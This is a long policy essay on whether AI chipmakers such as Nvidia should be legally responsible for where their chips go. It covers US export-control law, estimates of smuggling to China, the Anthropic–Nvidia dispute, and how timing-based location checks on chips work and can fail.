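# Should AI chipmakers such as Nvidia be legally responsible for knowing who uses their chips?

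## What US law asked of chip sellers up to May 2025

Most advanced AI systems run on specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most powerful ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Chips still reach China through resellers, shell companies and data centres in third countries, and US policymakers have argued since the ban began about how much legal responsibility the companies that design and sell the chips should bear for stopping this. When the debate intensified in spring 2025, those companies already had legal duties, some strict and others much less demanding than a newcomer might expect.

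### The chips and the chain of sales

The controls cover chips above a set level of computing power and the servers built around them. BIS scores a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Since October 2023, the controls have covered any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100 scores almost 16,000. The original 2022 test also considered how fast chips pass data to one another, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with a slower link, and could sell it in China for a year. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reported that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told a House panel that this gave China time to buy large numbers of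 H800s.

In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS gives military reasons for the controls, listing faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, signals intelligence and the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Before 2022, the controls mostly depended on whether a seller knew that an order was for a military user. As CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* recounts, China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made that hard to tell, and BIS switched to a ban on the whole country.

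TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia sells most of them to server makers such as Dell or Supermicro. A server maker may sell its machines to a data-centre operator or to a distributor that finds an operator later. The operator may use the chips to train its own AI models, or rent them out by the hour as a cloud company, sometimes to a customer in another country (the trade calls this remote access). The end user, the party that finally runs the chip, can therefore be three or four contracts away from Nvidia.

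### Knowledge, red flags and penalties

The Export Administration Regulations govern chip exports, and BIS's *General Prohibitions* sets out their ten bans. General Prohibition One forbids anyone to export a controlled item, or re-export it from one foreign country to another, without the licence required for its destination, regardless of what the exporter knew. A companion ban covers goods made abroad with American technology, which matters for chips from a Taiwanese factory. General Prohibition Five forbids "knowingly" supplying certain end users and uses, including weapons programmes. General Prohibition Ten is the one that reaches sellers further up the chain. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, transport, service or otherwise deal in an item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it.

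Under BIS's broad definition of knowledge, a seller knows a fact if it is sure of it or aware of "a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. Lawyers writing for Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, treat awareness of a high probability as fully equal to being sure. The standard is still harder to meet than negligence, so a seller that should have realised its buyer was a front, but didn't, probably falls outside it. BIS tried to close that gap in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), which proposed a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not", but the current definition keeps the old wording.

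The know-your-customer guidance that BIS attaches to the regulations is weaker than the banking duty of the same name, which requires finding out who the customer is before doing business. Unless a specific rule requires more, an exporter that sees no warning sign has "no affirmative duty" to verify what the customer tells it. It must inquire only when there is a red flag, such as a customer with almost no business background, an offer of cash for a very expensive item, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS also lists orders whose real owner is uncertain, such as a shipment to a distributor that would never use the equipment itself, and specifically mentions advanced computing items in that entry. If the answers do not explain the red flag and the exporter ships anyway, it risks BIS treating it as having known. An exporter also may not deliberately avoid learning about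 a sale, for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing end use, and what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* sets out civil and criminal penalties. BIS can impose a civil fine for any violation, or bar a company from exporting, without proving intent. A civil case under Prohibition Ten still needs proof of knowledge, however, because knowledge is part of the violation. The U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties* caps the civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. Criminal punishment, up to $1 million and for individuals up to 20 years in prison, requires wilfulness, which roughly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

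### One diverted chip

Suppose that in late May 2025 Nvidia sells an H100 in California to an American server maker. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells it to a Malaysian data-centre company that opened in 2024 and has no Chinese parent. The Malaysian company then ships the server to Shenzhen.

The Malaysian company clearly violated Prohibition One, whatever it believed, because it re-exported a controlled item to China without a licence. Its managers face criminal charges if they acted wilfully. Penalising the company and its managers is harder because they and their assets are abroad. BIS can cut the company off from American goods more easily than it can collect a fine.

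The server maker needed no licence to sell to Malaysia. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explained that month that sales were open to many destinations, with strict controls for China and certain listed groups of countries. Malaysia is in none of those groups. To break Prohibition Ten, the server maker would have had to know, in the extended sense, that the machine would be sent on. A new company with no website and no proof that it has the electricity to run the machine raises several red flags. A server maker that shipped without asking questions would risk liability, but probably not if it asked and received plausible answers and a signed certificate.

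Prohibition One, however, depends on the *ultimate* destination. If the server was always bound for Shenzhen and only stopped in Malaysia on the way, BIS could argue that the server maker itself exported to China without a licence, a violation that can bring a civil fine even if the maker did not know where the server was going. The know-your-customer guidance lets an exporter rely on its customer's word when it sees no red flags, but BIS says in the same document that the guidance does not change the regulations.

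Nvidia made a domestic sale to an established customer. Under Prohibition Ten, BIS would have to show that someone at Nvidia knew where the chip was going, perhaps a regional sales manager who had met the Malaysian buyer and heard about Shenzhen. A separate ban on causing or aiding a violation doesn't specify a state of mind, but BIS would be unlikely to win on it against a supplier that had no hint of trouble. Nvidia could also break the law later by servicing a chip it had sold lawfully, because Prohibition Ten covers servicing. If a support request came from Shenzhen, the chip's doubtful licence history would be a red flag.

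The analysis would change if the buyer had a Chinese parent company. The legal status of sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries in South-East Asia remained unclear enough that the think tank FDD (2026) was still describing a loophole a year later.

### Four separate duties

A legislature can make a seller check its buyer, check where the chip goes afterwards, report suspicions, or pay if the chip is diverted, and it can impose any of these duties without the others.

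| Duty | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Check the buyer before a sale | Partial. A seller had to inquire once it saw a red flag; BIS recommended more. |
| Check the chip's location after a sale | No general duty. An individual licence could impose one as a condition. |
| Report suspected diversion | No general duty. |
| Be liable when diversion happens | Yes for a seller's own unlicensed export, even without intent. For a diversion by someone else, generally only with knowledge. |

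Banks routinely file suspicious-activity reports, but export law has no equivalent requirement, as the third row shows. A person who learns of an export violation "may notify" BIS, and BIS specifies that this is not a reporting requirement. Two rules come close to one, though neither obliges a chip designer to pass on a suspicion about its customer's customer. The first is that anyone who has made a statement to BIS must correct it on learning that a material fact has changed. The server maker in the example might therefore have to correct its export papers, which named Malaysia, but Nvidia would not, because it filed nothing. The second is that a company that discloses its own violation can expect a lighter penalty, while a deliberate decision to hide a significant one counts against it.

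### Executive rules, January 2024 to May 2025

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal resembled the know-your-customer rules for banks, but it applied to renting out computing power, not to selling chips. The department had not made it final by May 2025.

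A year later, the outgoing Biden administration imposed a hard duty on chip factories. Huawei had allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under the January 2025 foundry rule, a factory had to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip. It could set the presumption aside if the designer was on an approved list (Nvidia was), or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For some newer customers, the factory also had to send its vetting records to BIS. For a related red flag, BIS lets a factory estimate the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area, and requires no further checks if the result is under the limit.

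This reversed the usual burden by requiring a foundry to show that an order was legitimate before shipping it. A seller of finished chips could still ship unless something looked wrong.

The AI Diffusion rule, announced the same month, took a different approach by requiring government approval for far more sales. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for a broad set of additional countries, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its allocation of chips, and refuse them after that. Data-centre operators could also apply for vetting in advance. A "universal" validated operator could build anywhere except arms-embargoed countries if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain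 allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. A "national" one could build in specified places up to a set scale. In the Malaysian example, the server maker would have needed a licence, a vetted buyer or an order small enough for the exception. A new company with no record would have needed BIS's approval before receiving a large shipment.

None of this took effect, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that Nvidia had opposed the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called its requirements burdensome, said it demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status, and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal was slow, and the definitions in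 force in August 2026 still referred to a category for AI model weights that the rule had created.

The guidance on diversion that BIS gave sellers that day was advisory. It added eleven red flags specific to AI chips. Several are sensible and concrete, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or floor space for the servers, or a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China. Others are very broad. The first, that the customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, applies to nearly every data-centre company founded since. BIS also advised sellers to look up a new customer's date of incorporation and owners, seek end-user certificates, and give extra scrutiny to sites with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for servers containing these chips. It called visiting the data centre, or sending an independent auditor, a "best practice".

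The guidance created no new violation, but it raised the risk of liability for careless sellers. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* pointed out that such documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters. After 13 May a company could hardly claim that it saw nothing suspicious in a residential delivery address for a rack of servers. A seller that collected the right signatures could still feel fairly safe, whether or not the signed statements were true.

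### The enforcement agency

Allen and his colleagues at CSIS have long argued that BIS itself is the weak point. In a 2022 report, they described analysts who tracked smuggling networks mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and who also used government databases that routinely crashed. They called for another $44.6 million a year, including $25 million for technology, with most of the rest for 48 enforcement positions. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written before the 2024 election, Allen wrote that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover every controlled technology and every country. In April 2025, he told the House panel that BIS's budget had fallen after inflation.

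That last claim depends on the starting year. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS funding rose 52% after inflation between 2013 and 2024. Funding then stayed at about $190 million in 2025, which is a cut after inflation. The staffing figures support Allen's case better. Of the 182 positions BIS gained over those years, 104 went to a new office for the security of communications supply chains, which has little to do with export controls. Licensing staff grew from 217 positions to 218, while the number of applications they processed rose by 53%. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, but BIS carried out only 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, for all goods worldwide. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so nobody can say with much confidence how many agents would be enough.

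BIS's budget has since grown, but by less than the administration wanted. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, partly to pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. That is a rise of about $44 million, close to what CSIS had wanted four years earlier. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS requested $450 million and 290 more agents for 2027. Torres Trade Law found that penalties also rose, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Funding may not be the only problem. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, blames much of the dysfunction on leaders who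 distrust their own career staff.

CSIS also sees a role for companies. Its 2025 analysis opposes hurried hardware mandates and prefers voluntary verification of end users, but it would require cloud companies to verify their customers as banks do. Its evidence arguably also supports requiring chip sellers to report warning signs. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military could sometimes set up a shell company in days, and that exposing one could take years. More agents would speed up these investigations, but agents need leads, and the seller is often the first to see an odd delivery address or a support call from the wrong country. In May 2025, the law did not require the seller to report such signs.

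A reporting duty needs a larger BIS, since reports are of little use without people to read them. The same evidence is a poor argument for making sellers liable for every diversion, because a front company that can deceive federal investigators for years can presumably deceive a seller too.

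## The 2025 dispute over smuggling and who should stop it

The case for giving chip sellers new duties depends partly on how much smuggling there is, and in 2025 Nvidia and the US government disagreed about whether there was any. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence" of diversion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called smuggling to China "just a fact" and feared that the cases his agency caught were "just the tip of the iceberg". *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a brief from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes both men.

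### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a June 2025 working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, those chips would have made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, or 6% of what it acquired for running them.

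Grunewald and Fist based the figure on two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies outside China buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. Wall Street Journal reporters had counted about 70 vendors in China advertising banned chips and confirmed 25, so Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Seventy vendors each selling 170 chips a month would move about 143,000 a year, but the possible totals range from fewer than 8,000 to 1.8 million. In the second route, real cloud companies in South and South-East Asia order in bulk and pass on part of what they receive. Grunewald and Fist ran the calculation many times with different values for each unknown, and describe the result as an extrapolation from known cases.

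Their evidence from Nvidia's sales in Singapore is weaker than it looks. They cite the 18% of Nvidia's revenue that came from there, far more than the region seemed to need. But Nvidia has said that the 18% reflects customers' billing addresses, according to Burke and Benson, who compiled a timeline of the controls for the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue.

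The newest full estimate, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, is much larger. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analyst Aqib Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

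| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates nearly agree for 2024. Most of the difference between 140,000 and 660,000 comes from adding a second year and from measuring computing power instead of counting chips, which raises the total because smugglers moved to Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation in 2025. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about vendors for half of its model.

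For the other half, Epoch AI added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations and reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Supermicro case rests on an indictment. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the missing chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Epoch AI discounts both cases because they are uncertain, then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It has little evidence of how much goes undetected, so it assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

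Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but this gap is large. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them than a Malaysian exporter does.

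Nvidia now concedes some smuggling but calls it "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported in October 2026. That is compatible with Epoch AI's median estimate, which amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, since smuggling can be trivial for Nvidia and still matter a great deal to the policy. In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely rented chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power, but much of the renting is legal, so anti-smuggling work would not stop it.

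### Whether sellers are the right people to stop it

Grunewald and Fist ask chip companies to vet buyers more thoroughly, require distributors to do the same, and show BIS their plans. They want BIS to require anyone who moves more than 100 controlled items abroad, or transfers them to a foreign owner, to report it within a month. They also want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could require foreign owners to use the software as a condition of importing chips.

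They cite a 2024 recommendation by Senate investigators that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to look into red flags and diversion follows, but they don't propose making sellers liable for every diversion. Their other proposals are for the government: more money for BIS, help from the intelligence agencies, whistleblower rewards of 10% to 30% of the penalty, and private lawsuits on the government's behalf.

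Those who want sellers to do this work argue that sellers profit from diverted chips and can spot diversion more cheaply than the state. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the first claim, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" because "it's profitable". Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

Nvidia is paid at the first sale, wherever the chip ends up. But American demand was so strong that, as Grunewald and Fist themselves note, Nvidia could have redirected risky Asian orders to customers at home. A diverted chip therefore earned Nvidia little more than a legitimate sale would have, and the smuggler took the mark-up. This weakens the charge that Nvidia gains from smuggling, but also means that turning away suspect buyers would have cost it little. Both points are weaker if supply catches up with demand.

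Sellers have little reason to check who ends up with their chips. Liability depends mainly on what a company knows, so learning less is safer. Individual staff may have stronger motives than their employers to overlook smuggling. One smuggler told the news site The Information that he obtained thousands of chips through "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives at firms such as Dell and Supermicro.

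Sellers have more money and information than BIS for detecting smuggling. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95% and its 2024 profit at $30 billion, compared with a BIS enforcement budget of about $55 million. Nvidia often negotiates large orders with both the buyer and the server maker, so it may know the intended user even when it doesn't sell to that user directly.

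Nvidia inspects some large orders itself, but smugglers have still fooled it. The Information reported that a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data centre. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. The chips stayed in the rented space long enough to satisfy the inspectors, and some weeks later the smugglers shipped them to China. A seller that visits once is not much harder to fool than a government inspector. The seller's advantage would come from checking repeatedly, which is the main argument for using software to check.

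### Where the comparison with banks fails

Some supporters of new duties want rules similar to those for banks, which must vet customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicions. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme to enforce its existing controls. The state gives banks some of the work of monitoring transactions because it cannot follow every one itself and the banks hold the records. This reasoning applies reasonably well to chips.

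But a bank keeps the account, so it sees each payment and can often stop one. Nvidia learns nothing more about a chip after handing it over unless the buyer asks for support or the chip sends data back. To match what a bank does after opening an account, a chip seller would need some form of location check, which is a separate and more contentious duty than vetting buyers.

Intermediaries further weaken the comparison. When an American bank handles payments for a foreign bank, US law requires it to vet the foreign bank but imposes no general duty to vet that bank's customers. An equivalent rule for chips would require Nvidia to vet Dell or Supermicro, which it already knows well, and leave vetting the Malaysian shell company to whoever sold it the servers. This falls short of what people usually mean when they say Nvidia should know who uses its chips.

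A rule modeled on banking would therefore have to apply to every seller in the chain. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* takes roughly this approach, proposing that the government certify chip distributors and require sellers to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. The CNAS notification rule would also apply to resellers abroad, and BIS could blacklist those that ignored it and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them. There is a decent case for making Nvidia check the final user as well on very large orders, since it already takes part in those negotiations.

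### Anthropic against Nvidia

The dispute became public on 30 April 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). The paper defended the AI Diffusion rule, which was due to take effect two weeks later. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed others "alongside live lobsters".

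Nvidia replied that American firms should "focus on innovation" and not "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic answered that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

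The lobster and false-pregnancy stories both had sources, but neither is much evidence about AI chips. According to the footnotes to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the woman with the false pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel desktop processors. The lobster case did involve Nvidia graphics cards, but only a few in a seafood truck, not a rack of AI servers. Anthropic also cited a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost around $50,000 on the black market. Its better evidence was a $390 million fraud case in Singapore over servers containing Nvidia chips, and press reports of single deals worth more than $100 million. Nvidia's reply addressed only the lobster and false-pregnancy stories.

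Anthropic wanted the government to keep the Diffusion rule, lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s that buyers in most countries could order without a licence, and increase funding for BIS. It also wanted countries with a high smuggling risk to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting very large data centres. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that in March Anthropic had called for controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal in China. These measures would have given governments and buyers more to do and left Nvidia with fewer places to sell freely, but Anthropic did not ask the government to make Nvidia responsible for its customers.

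Each company's position also served its business. The government had restricted the H20 in April, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. Huang told members of Congress that under the Diffusion rule the company would have to "retreat from the rest of the world". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and it buys computing power, which it said was in short enough supply to hold American labs back. Limits on foreign sales would hurt its rivals and could leave more chips for companies like itself. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) noted that Microsoft, like Nvidia, lobbied for looser rules. The administration withdrew the Diffusion rule in May, as Nvidia had wanted.

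### Nvidia's objections to tracking

The same month, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The debate then shifted from where Nvidia could sell its chips to what it had to do after selling them.

Sellers say they cannot police goods that other companies have bought and resold. Nvidia usually responds to smuggling reports by saying it insists that its customers and partners "strictly adhere" to export rules. A chip designer has no legal power over a distributor's customer in Malaysia, but it has commercial power because server makers cannot easily replace its chips. Grunewald and Fist suggest that Nvidia refuse to supply partners that skip checks, and a US industry association says some chip companies already contractually forbid resale and audit their distributors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that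 Nvidia has called location verification by software "technically feasible to develop". These replies support requiring a seller to use the means it has, but not punishing it when a smuggler gets past them.

Nvidia objected most strongly on security grounds. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a built-in way to disable a chip remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so anyone who stole the key to such a switch could do serious harm. The company cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a built-in way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the project failed.

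This is a good argument against kill switches, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* pointed out that the bill did not require them. CAIS Action Fund replied that a location check times a signal to estimate where a chip is, to within about 50 miles, and that it does not read the chip's data and cannot shut the chip down. The Clipper chip, by contrast, was designed to let the government read private messages. CAIS Action Fund also quoted Nvidia's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

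The quotation omits the word "optional" from Nvidia's phrase "optional software features", and a check that the law requires is not optional in the ordinary sense, even if the owner runs it. CAIS Action Fund also overstates the bill when it says the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, found a better reason for worry in the Senate version, which requires two government departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The fear that tracking could lead to remote disabling therefore has some basis, but it is a much stronger argument for writing a firm ban on kill switches into the law than for opposing the measurement of a chip's location.

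Even then, any function that answers messages from outside gives an attacker something to probe, and the Center worries that hackers could locate the chips in sensitive government and military systems. CAIS Action Fund answers that the check would use channels that data-centre chips already use to prove their identity and report their temperature and power consumption. If so, the added risk is probably small, though it depends on how well Nvidia writes the software.

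The last objection is that costs and distrust would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. The Center expects location checks to need extra components and power, and to slow chips down slightly. That would matter for a hardware design, but much less for the software check that CNAS and CAIS Action Fund favour. Distrust is harder to dismiss, because a foreign government may dislike an American tracking rule even if the code is harmless. CAIS Action Fund's main answer is that Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for the H20 alone was around 1.8 million, leaving few to export. This reply was strong in 2025 but weakens as Chinese production grows.

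CAIS Action Fund also argues that tracking would increase exports, since the government could approve sales to riskier countries if it could see where the chips went. This is plausible, but it depends on officials loosening the rules in return. A seller could easily end up with both the tracking duty and the old restrictions.

### China's accusations

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator alleged that the chip contained technology to track it and shut it down remotely, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), and demanded documents from the company. Nvidia denied that its chips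 had backdoors.

TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* reported that the regulator gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. Neither is evidence about the H20, because a proposal to add a feature suggests, if anything, that chips don't yet have it, and a company can have a technology without having put it in a particular product.

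Nvidia published its statement against kill switches the following week, in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* described it as a reply to pressure from both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia assured Chinese customers that its chips had no hidden features and urged Congress not to require any. The summons strengthened its case to Congress, because a bill that had not passed was already giving a foreign government grounds to distrust American hardware. Supporters of the bill replied that location checks are not backdoors, but that distinction was unlikely to satisfy Beijing, which had also complained about tracking.

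The security worry's effect on sales is unclear. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* described a cool reception for the returning chips and new security requirements, and linked both to China's wariness of American control over its supply. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors, so it might have restricted the H20 whatever Congress proposed. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April ban, but it restricted imports after the ban ended, and sales did not resume. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the three-month ban. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban, but Epoch AI could not tell whether it rose again after Beijing restricted legal imports.

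## How a chip's location can be checked, and where the check fails

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly have in mind a check that estimates a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and a server. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published a year before the bill, Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several ways of locating a chip and preferred this one. A satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres, but it works badly inside a data centre full of metal and radio noise, and other researchers had faked GPS signals for about $200. Internet addresses and nearby Wi-Fi networks can also locate a device, but they are about as easy to fake. Timing is far less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake because messages cannot travel faster than light.

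### Timing a reply

The check starts by establishing which chip is replying, a step called attestation. An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature without learning the secret key.

A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, then sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and the clock measures a real journey to wherever the key is and back. That time sets an upper limit on the distance:

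distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the limit on how far away the chip can be.

If a chip registered in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore, is actually there, it can reply to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, a reply through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, because the signal needs 13 milliseconds each way even along a perfectly straight cable.

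| Fastest reply to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | No |
| 23 ms | 2,300 km | Not in Shenzhen, but possibly on Hainan island, about 2,000 km away |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Possibly, even if it is really in Johor |

Radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than light travels through glass. A smuggler with a perfect radio link could in theory cut the Shenzhen reply time to about 17 milliseconds. A cautious regulator can use the higher speed in the formula, which gives a limit that nobody can physically beat. The Johor chip's 3-millisecond reply would still pass easily, because it would show that the chip is at most 450 km away.

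One nearby server is enough to rule out China, but finding the chip within Malaysia takes several. If a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, gets its reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 500 km of that city, where the two circles overlap. IAPS thought a location check to catch smuggling was probably worth adding to chips "as soon as possible", but that pinpointing any chip anywhere still needed research.

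### Cheats and false alarms

A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away, and a smuggler in Shenzhen needs it to look nearer. Relaying the message through a computer in Johor doesn't help either, because the relay has to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the answer.

As well as applying the strict limit, some systems estimate the chip's most likely position from the speeds that internet traffic normally reaches. These estimates are easier to fool. Suppose the operator assumes 100 km per millisecond, because ordinary traffic takes detours and queues at routers. A smuggler in Shenzhen with a dedicated fibre line might reply to a server in Singapore with a round trip of 30 milliseconds, and the system would place the chip 1,500 km from Singapore, well short of China. A smuggler could also shift the estimate by slowing the replies to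 some servers and not others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes both kinds of manipulation and suggests dense networks of landmark servers near high-risk countries, and a central registry of where each chip should be.

The strict limit has a different weakness. It causes false alarms, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. If the Johor chip's traffic took a detour like that, its reply might take 30 milliseconds, and the operator could not rule out Shenzhen. After some experiments with real network timings, Brass and Aarne thought a check using the vacuum speed of light might fail to clear correctly located chips more than half the time.

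Repeating the check helps, because the fastest of many replies contains the least added delay. Putting a landmark server close to the data centre also helps. A slow reply by itself still doesn't prove that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be, and a law that treated one as a violation would punish companies for having a poor internet connection.

### What gets past the check

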